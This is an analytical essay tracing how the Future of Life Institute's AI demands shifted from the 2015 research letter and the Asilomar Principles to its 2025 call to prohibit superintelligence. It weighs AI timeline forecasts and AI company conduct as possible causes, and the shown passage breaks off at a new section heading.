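# Why the Future of Life Institute moved from cooperative principles to demands for prohibition

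## The institute and how its demands changed from 2015 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all from advanced artificial intelligence. It is headquartered in Campbell, California, and has a little over 35 staff. It is much better known than its size would suggest, mostly because of its open letters. In January 2017 FLI published 23 principles for AI, which it had developed with researchers and executives from the companies building the technology. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which several of those companies had by then made their stated goal.

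Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most of them. *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), from the French news agency AFP, makes a similar distinction, saying that AGI would match human intellectual capabilities and superintelligence would exceed them. The boundary is blurry in practice, because a system that equals people at most tasks will probably be far ahead of them at some. FLI has itself used "superhuman AGI" as another name for superintelligence. The scope of a ban on superintelligence therefore depends on where one thinks superintelligence begins.

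### Founders, grants and conferences

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: the cosmologists Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had co-founded Skype; and the researchers Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna. FLI's *Our history* begins with a launch event at MIT that May. Volunteers ran the institute at first, with Krakovna coordinating them, according to FLI. The staff has grown a great deal since, but all five founders are on the board listed in FLI's *Our people*, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. The change in FLI's demands therefore did not come from new people taking over its leadership.

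FLI's early work on AI consisted of conferences and grants. In January 2015 it held a four-day meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for "the world's leading AI builders" and experts in economics, law and ethics to find promising lines of research. FLI excluded the press and barred participants from sharing a speaker's remarks without permission so that people would talk candidly, according to its *AI conference* (2015).

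Within three weeks, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial, a gift that Galef's *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (2015) announced on 22 January. FLI then invited researchers to submit proposals, a process that GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes from a funder's side. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that 37 projects won funding, with extra money from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. One project received $136,000 to study how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control". About £1 million went to two centres at Oxford and Cambridge for policy and technical work on machine intelligence, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). FLI ran further grant rounds in 2018 and 2021, the latter after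 a very large cryptocurrency gift.

FLI had close ties to AI companies in this period. By 2017 Krakovna was working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, while also representing FLI. FLI held its second conference that January at Asilomar, California, and three of the seven members of the scientific organising committee had posts at Microsoft, Google or IBM. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme and the list of guests, many of whom went on to run the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI sat on a panel about law, and Dario Amodei, then also at OpenAI and now the head of its rival Anthropic, sat on one about technical research that might improve the odds of a good outcome. All three founders of DeepMind attended, as did Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Larry Page of Google. None of the sponsors was an AI company, but one was Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI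 a little over a year earlier. Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who would make the 2021 gift, is in the group photograph.

FLI campaigned against some technologies in these years, particularly autonomous and nuclear weapons, but it aimed those campaigns mainly at states. It was on friendly terms with the AI laboratories.

### Five documents

FLI's first open letter on AI came out of the Puerto Rico meeting. In the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask anyone to stop anything. Tegmark had circulated the text to find common ground between people who feared that superintelligence might end humanity and people who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning their field,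 and he succeeded. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn also co-founded, counted more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, including the three DeepMind founders. The longer list includes LeCun, Sutskever and Jen-Hsun Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. A research agenda attached to the letter presented the danger of losing control of a superintelligence as a problem for scientists to study.

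The Asilomar Principles of January 2017 kept to the same tone, and the way FLI produced them helps explain why. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) reports that FLI surveyed participants before the meeting, had small groups debate the drafts, surveyed everyone again, and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported. Under this rule, any group making up slightly more than a tenth of the participants could block a principle. Because so many participants came from companies, a demand that companies halt their work would have been very unlikely to pass.

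Many of the principles that survived concern how developers should behave. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". AI systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need "strict safety and control measures". Anyone who builds superintelligence should do so to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone rather than one state or organisation. That last principle sets conditions for building superintelligence and leaves open the possibility that someone will build it. Dan Weld of the University of Washington, whom FLI quoted among the signatories, was still bothered by the mild principle against assuming upper limits on future AI. He thought that worry about superhuman machines distracted from job losses and terrorism. In a newsletter that winter, the Future of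 Life Institute (2017) described the principles as "aspirational goals" and expected a major change to come "over unknown timescales".

Six years passed before FLI asked AI companies to stop anything, but it began lobbying governments about AI in general sooner. In June 2020 it urged the European Commission to plan for future AI capabilities when drafting rules and to resist industry lobbying. In March 2022 Tegmark testified in the European Parliament on regulating general-purpose systems. FLI's own chronology lists both events.

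OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, and about two weeks later FLI responded with what became its best-known letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If that could not happen quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Fortune (2023) pointed out that FLI had not explained how the pause would be verified.

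Much of the Pause letter still followed the cooperative approach of the 2017 Asilomar principles. FLI wanted the labs to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts. It quoted OpenAI's earlier remark that developers might at some point need outside review and slower growth, and added, "That point is now." But it also quoted the Asilomar principle about planning for advanced AI with commensurate care, and said that nobody was doing so. FLI wrote that such weighty decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", some of whom had been its guests when it drew up the principles. In a footnote, it listed precedents for stopping a technology, including human cloning and human germline modification.

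About fourteen months after calling for a six-month pause, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) backed "a moratorium on developing artificial superintelligence for at least 15 years" in *Our Position on AI* (2024), a policy page with no signatories. The moratorium would end only once developers could offer safety guarantees in proportion to the risks and were pursuing widespread benefit, and the world had gone through a process of "global deliberation and consent". FLI also kept asking for a pause in new training runs at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. It accused those firms of recklessness and called regulation "the only mechanism" that could supply the missing oversight.

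In February 2025, FLI's executive director at the time published a long essay under his own name, *How to not build AGI*. Aguirre (2025) argued that "AGI is not inevitable" and proposed a way to prevent it. A director's essay is not an organisation's policy, but it shows that he wanted to draw the line at AGI, well short of superintelligence, eight months before FLI made a public demand about superintelligence alone.

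That demand was the one-sentence Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in". FLI explained the Statement to reporters in a press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, by Hardin (2026), whose date is a mistake. The definitions differ slightly here too. Hardin described superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the Statement's preamble has "essentially all cognitive tasks", a considerably higher bar. The blogger thezvi reproduced the preamble in full in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

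The dates on FLI's website need checking before they are used in an argument about causes. The copy of Hardin's press release there is dated 27 March 2026, and FLI's list of open letters has the Statement under 22 September 2025, but both AFP and FLI's next newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, gave the release date as 22 October 2025. The dates on older documents have similar problems. The research letter's page shows 28 October 2015, although Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it on 11 January. The page with the Asilomar Principles shows August 2017, but CSER (2017) reported on 31 January that people were already signing them. The Pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, a week before Fortune covered it as news.

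Given that record, the date on the 2024 position is also somewhat suspect, and a lot depends on it. The page shows 27 May 2024. FLI's chronology lists the document under June 2024, which is close, and the past work FLI cites in it all dates from 2024 or earlier. The chronology also calls it an "updated" position, so an earlier version may have existed. A long moratorium on superintelligence was therefore FLI policy about 17 months before the Statement, and possibly for longer.

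### What changed and what did not

The move from principles to prohibition involved four changes, which happened at different times. FLI turned from companies towards governments, asked for a longer halt, changed what the halt would cover, and sought support from the public as well as experts.

| Document | Whom FLI addressed | Length of the halt | What would halt | Whose support FLI sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
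| Research letter, January 2015 | AI researchers | None | Nothing | AI scientists |
| Asilomar Principles, January 2017 | Researchers and developers | None | Nothing | Conference participants, then other signatories |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs, with governments as the fallback | At least 6 months | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Experts and industry figures, then anyone willing to sign |
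| 2024 position, May 2024 | Mainly governments | At least 15 years for superintelligence | Superintelligence, plus new frontier training runs | No signatories; worldwide consent before any lifting |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Governments, by implication | No fixed term | Superintelligence | The general public, alongside experts |

The Statement names no addressee, but only governments can enforce a prohibition on an entire industry, so it is most naturally read as addressed to them. FLI's turn towards governments was a shift in emphasis that began with its European lobbying in 2020, before it had asked for any halt. FLI still tries to influence the companies as well. In September 2026 its director of policy, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, responded to a joint declaration by heads of state by urging pressure on the companies themselves.

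The length of the halt FLI demanded increased most between March 2023 and May 2024. After that, FLI stopped specifying a length. A prohibition with no fixed term sounds harsher than one of 15 years, but it could in principle end sooner, if scientists agreed and the public consented. The safety condition may even have become easier to meet. FLI's 2024 position required "provable" guarantees, whereas the Statement requires a consensus among scientists, who agree on many things that nobody can prove.

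FLI asked for a narrower halt in October 2025 than it had in March 2023, and this is the part of its demands that fits least well with a story of steady escalation. The Pause letter would have stopped work at the leading labs that same week if they had obeyed it, whereas the Statement covers only systems that might turn out to be superintelligent. thezvi, who declined to sign the Pause letter but signed the Statement, argued that if its loudest critics were right that superintelligence was years away, the prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime. The Statement also leaves out the pause on frontier training runs that FLI had supported in 2024, and it sets a higher threshold than Aguirre's essay did. Any explanation of the change has to account for this narrower scope as well as the harder word "prohibition".

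The change in whose support FLI sought is the easiest to see. DeepMind's three founders had been among the first to sign in 2015. In 2025 the list that FLI gave the press included Steve Bannon, once an adviser to Donald Trump, Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, evangelical leaders, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the musician will.i.am. AFP counted more than 700 names on the first day. FLI had almost 65,000 by the time of its newsletter and later more than 134,000, against about 32,000 for the Pause letter. The Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit, thought it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, as CAIS told its newsletter readers. Alongside the signatures FLI released a national poll in which 64% of Americans held that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control, and 5% supported the existing, unregulated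 course. (Tegmark's line in the press release, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, seems to count everyone who did not choose the existing course. The 64% is the better figure.)

Experts continued to sign as the public joined them. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most eminent researchers in the field, signed both the first document and the last. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt had been at Asilomar in 2017, before the celebrity phase. The heads of the frontier companies are missing from the last document. FLI's newsletter mentions two AI executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and some researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no founder of DeepMind and no chief executive of a leading lab. The public also gained a formal role, since its consent was one of the two conditions for lifting the ban. FLI has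 involved the public further with its 2026 campaigns.

FLI has always expected great benefits from AI. In 2015 the research letter called the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable", in 2023 FLI looked forward to a long "AI summer", and in 2025 Hardin wrote of controllable tools for health, energy and education. In 2015 FLI expected these benefits to come from increasingly capable AI in general, so long as research kept it safe. By 2024 it had come to think that most of what people want from AI does not require highly general systems, and that developers should build AI for specific problems instead. That belief makes a ban much easier to support, because on this view little is lost by waiting.

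FLI's demands have also always been conditional, and the conditions are related. In 2017 the Asilomar signatories accepted superintelligence on terms that included "widely shared ethical ideals," and in 2025 FLI opposed it until terms that included "strong public buy-in" were met. The 2017 terms let work continue before they were met, while the 2025 demand would stop it until they were.

People disagree about how much the condition softens the prohibition. Russell, in a comment that FLI included in its own press release, denied that the Statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the exchange that thezvi collected, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet about a plain declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" element worried him because he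 could not see how the research needed to establish safety would proceed under such a rule, and he feared the kind of global authority that enforcement might need. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, since he assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. Tegmark replied that people rightly wanted to ban child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The analogy answers the complaint that the Statement is vague, but it is a weaker answer to Ball's worry about research, because nobody needed to employ children to find out whether child labour was harmful. Because the Statement doesn't specify how to measure consensus or public support, a government could read it as a demanding licensing rule or as a ban with no realistic end.

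### Three tests for a proposed cause

Five things could have produced these changes. FLI's leaders may have shortened their timelines, meaning their estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. The AI companies may have behaved in ways that made cooperation look pointless. Political changes may have made some approaches possible and ruled out others. The 2021 gift, which made FLI rich, may have contributed. Or FLI's leaders may have held the relevant convictions all along. These explanations can work together. Some may be triggers, which explain why a change came when it did. Others may be enabling conditions, such as a large budget, which make a change possible or larger without deciding its direction.

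A cause must come before the change it explains, and the four parts of this change happened at different times, so each part has to be checked separately. An event in 2025 came too late to explain the 15-year moratorium proposed in May 2024, though it might explain why FLI took its case to the public in October 2025. The 2021 gift came too late to explain the letter to the European Commission in June 2020. Many things happened before March 2023, so timing alone is weak evidence that any one of them caused a later change.

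A proposed cause should fit what FLI said and did at the time. Recollections from years later are weaker evidence than what people wrote in the month they acted. But organisations choose their public reasons partly to suit an audience, so FLI's conduct deserves more weight than its statements, including whom it invited, what it paid for and which allies it was prepared to lose. A reason that first appears in FLI's documents after the demand it would explain may well be a later justification.

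Comparing FLI with other organisations that share its cause can help explain why its demands changed. These groups saw the same technical progress and dealt with the same companies and governments. If some of them carried on cooperating, the shared cause was not enough by itself to produce a call for prohibition. If a group without FLI's money arrived at the same demand, the money was not necessary. There are few such groups, and they read and fund one another, so cases where they diverged are more informative than cases where they agreed.

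## Shorter expected timelines to human-level AI

When FLI published the Asilomar Principles in January 2017, AI researchers as a group thought that machines able to do everything human workers do were more than four decades away. By the time FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the head of OpenAI was talking about five years. Perhaps FLI's leaders concluded that they had less time and changed their demands to match. This explains fairly well why FLI began asking for a halt, but much less well why the proposed halt grew to 15 years and then lost its end date.

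### Why a shorter timeline favours delay

Suppose researchers need ten years to work out how to keep AGI under control, and they start today. If AGI is 45 years away, they will finish with 35 years to spare. Halting AI development would add to an already ample margin, but it would also delay useful products and antagonise the companies that would later have to apply the research. Someone who expects AGI in 45 years should therefore fund research and stay on good terms with the companies, which is roughly what FLI did between 2015 and 2017.

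If AGI is five years away, the researchers will be only halfway through when it arrives. More money might speed them up, but probably not by a factor of two, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A delay of five years would let them finish. In general:

delay needed = research time − time until AGI (or zero, if the research will finish first)

Nobody knows either quantity, so it is more realistic to ask how likely the research is to finish too late. In 2016 AI researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within nine years, so even then a ten-year programme had slightly more than a 10% chance of being late. That is a high risk if the result could be human extinction. In 2017, someone who accepted these numbers could have argued for a delay, and shorter timelines later strengthened that argument.

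The formula also limits how long a delay a short timeline can justify. If preparations take ten years, the delay needed grows as AGI gets closer but never exceeds ten years, even if AGI would otherwise arrive tomorrow. Someone who wants a 15-year halt must expect preparations to take about 15 years, add a generous margin for error, or have some other reason for halting.

The argument also depends on a halt binding everyone. If only the careful developers stopped, the others would reach AGI almost as soon, and the researchers would gain very little time.

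### What researchers and forecasters expected

The main evidence on AI researchers' expectations comes from surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran with colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on a survey conducted in May and June 2016 among people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded. The survey was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than AGI because it covers physical work as well as cognitive tasks.

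Some respondents named the years by which they thought the probability of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others gave probabilities for 10, 25 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% after 45 years, in 2061.

The exact year is unreliable. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Some respondents were asked when machines would take over every occupation, instead of every task, and they expected it to take 122 years, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Because wording matters so much, a change between two surveys with the same wording is more informative than either result.

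Researchers' forecasts hardly changed for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in late 2019 and reported a date of 2060, though it defined the milestone differently. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions between June and August 2022. The 738 people who replied, 17% of those contacted, gave a date of 2059, which AI Impacts later corrected to 2060.

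The forecast moved sharply earlier in autumn 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, widened the survey to six publication venues. The 2,778 researchers who responded gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On those figures, a ten-year research programme starting that autumn had a 10% to 50% chance of finishing too late. The question's wording still affected the answers, with the 50% point 17 years away for people who named years and 34 for people who gave probabilities. But even 34 years was less than the 37 in the combined 2022 forecast, so wording alone cannot explain the shift.

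Researchers' expectations about particular skills changed much less than their forecasts for human-level AI. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later.

The forecasting website Metaculus provides a more continuous record because participants can revise their forecasts at any time. The site combines these forecasts into one and scores participants for accuracy. The participants are volunteers, who may well take AI more seriously than most people do. Aguirre co-founded Metaculus, so at least one of FLI's leaders had good reason to follow its forecasts. The site has run an easier question about "weak" AGI and a harder one about a general AI system that also has some skill in robotics.

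In mid-2023 The Decoder reported that the forecast date for weak AGI had reached January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of forecasting tournaments, recorded both Metaculus medians on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Longterm Wiki saved copies of the harder question's page in February and March 2026.

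| Date | Forecast or event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | AI researchers, 352 responses | 2061 |
| January 2017 | FLI's Asilomar Principles | |
| Late 2019 | AI researchers, different definition | 2060 |
| Early 2020 | Metaculus, easier question | About 2051 |
| June–August 2022 | AI researchers, 738 responses | 2060 |
| 31 October 2022 | Metaculus, easier question | 2028 |
| 31 October 2022 | Metaculus, harder question | 2040 |
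| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, then FLI's Pause letter | |
| Mid-2023 | Metaculus, easier question | January 2026 |
| Autumn 2023 | AI researchers, 2,778 responses | 2047 |
| May 2024 | FLI's 2024 position | |
| December 2024 | Metaculus, harder question | 2031 |
| October 2025 | FLI's Superintelligence Statement | |
| 26 February 2026 | Metaculus, harder question | April 2033 |
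| 15 March 2026 | Metaculus, harder question | September 2032 |

### Dating the shift

Metaculus's forecast date for weak AGI moved about 23 years closer before ChatGPT came out and only about two more by the middle of 2023, so a sudden change in timelines after ChatGPT does not easily explain FLI's reaction a few months later. In October 2022, the forecast on Metaculus, which Aguirre had co-founded, gave an even chance of weak AGI within six years, and FLI was still not asking anyone to stop. Aguirre may have paid more attention to the site's harder AGI question, where the forecast of 2040 still left time for a good deal of research. But that date had also come much closer, from roughly 50 years away in 2020.

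A shorter forecast was therefore not enough to make FLI demand a halt. The release of GPT-4, about two weeks before the Pause letter, fits the timing much better. Timing alone would be weak evidence, but Tegmark's account also supports this explanation. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), an interview with the news site Semafor six months after the letter, he recalled that progress had outrun most people's expectations and that there was "a huge amount of pent up anxiety" which people hid for fear of looking like Luddites. Three years earlier, he said, most experts had thought that AI with GPT-4's command of language was decades away. On this account, GPT-4 showed how fast AI was moving, and Tegmark's main aim with the letter was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

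The researcher surveys don't show whether expected timelines shortened before or after the Pause letter. AI Impacts stopped accepting responses on 3 August 2022 and ran its next survey in autumn 2023, so the 13-year jump happened sometime between the two, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter all came out in that period. Grace and colleagues mention the letter among the notable events of that year, and it may itself have shortened some researchers' timelines.

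### What the leaders said about timelines

In a podcast interview recorded a few hours before FLI released the Pause letter, Tegmark predicted that AGI would arrive much sooner than most safety researchers expected. He argued that safety research was not keeping up and that a coordinated pause was the only chance to make the necessary changes. The interview is the strongest reason to think that shorter timelines helped to cause the letter, because it shows his views at the time rather than his later recollection of them.

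In the Semafor interview that September, Tegmark told Albergotti that he saw "a huge shift in timelines" when he talked to company leaders and leading researchers, from decades to "two years from now, one year from now". He thought people had worried less before because they assumed they had decades to solve the problem. He said he did not know when AGI would arrive, but he cited a Metaculus forecast of 2026, with superintelligence perhaps a year later. He also argued that delay would give government, as well as researchers, more time. Technology was moving faster than policymaking, he said, and safety standards would slow the riskiest work until policymakers caught up.

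Tegmark and FLI's other leaders were mostly hearing from people at or near the AI companies, who expected AGI much sooner than the field as a whole. That same autumn, the 2,778 researchers in the survey gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047, 24 years away. The survey's milestone was stricter than AGI, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Aguirre later overstated how widely experts agreed. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the full essay that includes *How to not build AGI*, he wrote that expert estimates had fallen over ten years from "decades (or centuries) to single-digit years". He thought the vast majority of experts could no longer defend the idea that AGI was decades away. The 2023 survey, the largest of its kind, does not support this. He had better evidence in the beliefs of company leaders, the growth in computing power, and Metaculus forecasts whose median date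 for AGI was two to five years away.

Aguirre, FLI's executive director, also made his own guesses about how developers would close the gap in each ability where AI still lagged behind human experts. He thought there was a 95% chance that scaling up current techniques would be enough to bring reasoning to human level. For planning, he gave an 85% chance to combining those techniques with other known ones. Even for originality, he saw only a 10% chance that developers would need something new. He concluded that AI was on track to surpass people broadly without any further breakthrough, which gave him reasons apart from the surveys to expect a short timeline.

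In October 2025 the organisers of the Superintelligence Statement told TIME that they had started a new campaign focused more narrowly on superintelligence because it could arrive in as little as one to two years. Aguirre told the magazine that "time is running out."

FLI did not put this estimate in the documents it released that day. According to the preamble of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), leading companies aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade". In Hardin's press release, Aguirre objected that the companies' race was "wildly out of step" with what the public wanted and with what scientists thought safe. FLI may have left the estimate out so that people with longer timelines could sign. Without it, the public case for the prohibition did not depend on superintelligence being one or two years away.

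Aguirre told TIME that machines will be in charge once superintelligence exists, "whether it's soon or it takes a while." He had also written in *Keep the Future Human* that many of the risks would remain even if researchers solved the technical problem of making AI do what people want. If so, the end of the ten-year research programme would not justify going ahead, and a longer timeline would not remove the case for a ban.

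### How the forecasts have fared

AI progress since then mostly supports FLI's leaders in expecting AGI soon, which weakens any suspicion that short timelines were a convenient argument for something they wanted anyway. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

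Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they were earning $100 billion a year by July.

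The surveyed researchers' forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Respondents to a December 2024 survey, which Todd cites, still expected this in about 2054. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model produced a proof for one of the seven in September 2026.

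Some forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this figure to about 75%. Todd estimates 70–90%. Although AI 2027 was an especially aggressive forecast, it was closer to the actual pace than most others.

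FLI's leaders were thus right to give company insiders more weight than surveys, although the dates they passed on were too early. The "one year" and "two years" that Tegmark was hearing in September 2023 had passed by September 2025, and in March 2026 Metaculus forecasters still put the first general AI system more than six years away. The organisers' two-year estimate from October 2025 could still prove right, since it runs until October 2027. Most of the evidence in Todd's review appeared after FLI published the Statement, so it cannot have prompted the Statement, but it does make the belief in short timelines look sincere and reasonable.

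### Whether the demands followed the forecasts

If timelines drove FLI's demands, the demands should have changed when timelines did. From 2016 to 2022, the researchers' forecasts fit this pattern, since their expected date for human-level AI stayed near 2060 and FLI did not ask for a halt. Metaculus forecasts fit less well, because they moved decades earlier between 2020 and October 2022 and FLI still did not ask for one. It began lobbying European officials in 2020, but only about rules for AI.

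The increase from six months to 15 years is harder to explain. Forecasts shortened around this time, with the date on the harder Metaculus question moving from 2040 in October 2022 to 2031 in December 2024. But in the example with a ten-year programme and AGI five years away, a six-month pause would leave the researchers four and a half years short, while a 15-year moratorium would give them three times the delay they needed. No plausible change in timelines between March 2023 and May 2024 is large enough to explain the difference. FLI must have intended the two halts for different purposes, or changed its mind about how much preparation the world needed.

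In the autumn after the Pause letter, The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* (2023) reported that Tegmark wanted companies to stop making models more powerful until they could meet agreed safety standards. This condition replaced the letter's six-month limit, which makes sense if he did not know how long the preparations would take. That uncertainty was about safety and governance and had little to do with the date of AGI.

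After 2024, FLI's demands became stricter even as expected timelines lengthened, at least on Metaculus. The forecast for the harder milestone moved from 2031 in December 2024 to April 2033 in February 2026. Between those two forecasts, Aguirre published his essay against building AGI and FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

This is evidence against a simple link, though not very strong evidence. The forecast slipped by about two years over 14 months, so the expected wait barely changed. The harder question requires robotics, which FLI's definition of superintelligence does not. The organisers' "as little as one to two years" was also the early end of a range, whereas Metaculus reports a median. Still, Tegmark had cited Metaculus in 2023 and Aguirre in March 2025, when its forecasts were short. The estimate the organisers gave TIME was far shorter than the Metaculus forecast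 of a few months later. People who want to convey urgency tend to quote the shortest estimate available, and FLI's leaders may have done so.

Shorter timelines help explain the Statement's narrower scope. In 2023 superintelligence seemed remote to many people, so it made sense to ask for a pause on the next generation of models. If superintelligence might be only a year or two away, an organisation can target it directly without seeming to discuss science fiction. Shorter timelines do not explain the requirement for strong public support, because the argument about research time does not imply that the public should have to agree before work resumes.

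### Other people with short timelines

People who believe AGI is close do not necessarily want to stop it. In September 2025, SpaceDaily reported, Sam Altman said that superintelligence could arrive within five years, and OpenAI continued to build towards it. He and FLI's leaders disagreed much less about when it would arrive than about what to do about it.

AI companies keep building a technology they warn about partly for commercial reasons, since they have grown enormously while doing so. But shorter timelines also strengthen an argument for building. If a less careful rival will have AGI in a few years regardless, stopping gives the rival the lead and gives the world little extra time. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied this argument to countries in September 2026, when he ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. Aguirre thinks everyone in the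 race mistakenly believes that they would be the best steward of the power AGI brings.

So the disagreement is about whether a halt could bind everyone. Tegmark told Albergotti that people exaggerated the problem with China. He argued that its government had cracked down on its own technology companies more than the American government had, and would not want one of them to build a superintelligence that could overthrow it. On this view, each government could restrain its companies out of self-interest, before any treaty. Someone who accepts this will see a short timeline as a reason to call for a halt quickly, while someone who agrees with Bessent will see it as a reason to develop AI faster.

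The surveys of AI researchers also suggest that timelines and policy views are only loosely related. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of human-level AI moved by about a year, yet the share of respondents who wanted society to prioritize safety research more rose from 49% to 69%, according to AI Impacts. By 2023 the expected date had moved 13 years earlier, and researchers still disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

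Others with short timelines favor slowing AI down. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years. He works on aligning it with human intentions and wants governments to slow the race now, as Reed reports. The AI Futures Project thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence permanently, but in Axios' *First look* (2026) it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. FLI's 15-year moratorium could have ended at about the same time, in 2039, if governments had adopted it in 2024.

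## The conduct of AI companies and the limits of voluntary commitments

In March 2023, FLI asked all AI labs to halt voluntarily, and no leading lab complied. The companies' conduct explains much of FLI's turn from companies to governments. It explains less of the change from seeking standards to seeking a ban, and Tegmark has said that he never expected the companies to stop.

### How a refusal leads to a demand for law

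Suppose two labs would both rather pause than race. If one pauses alone, it loses customers and staff to the other. Each lab therefore carries on unless it is confident its rival will stop too. An open letter cannot give it that confidence, but a government can, at least within its own borders, by punishing any lab that carries on. Someone who thinks the companies are stuck in this position will ask for a law once a request fails, even if they think well of the people in charge.

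The companies may also not want to stop. If so, the case for law is stronger and the case for cooperation weaker, since there is little use in helping rivals coordinate a pause that neither wants. FLI's leaders left open whether the companies were unable to stop because of competition or unwilling to. In September 2023 Tegmark blamed intense competition for "a race to the bottom", as The Decoder reported. That same month, in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Aguirre complained that the companies admitted a pause might be necessary but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how it might happen.

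On either view, the law could take many forms. Governments control drug companies and airlines with licences and inspections, without banning medicines or air travel altogether. The companies' refusal gave FLI a reason to want binding rules, but it needed a further reason to want a prohibition.

### After the Pause letter

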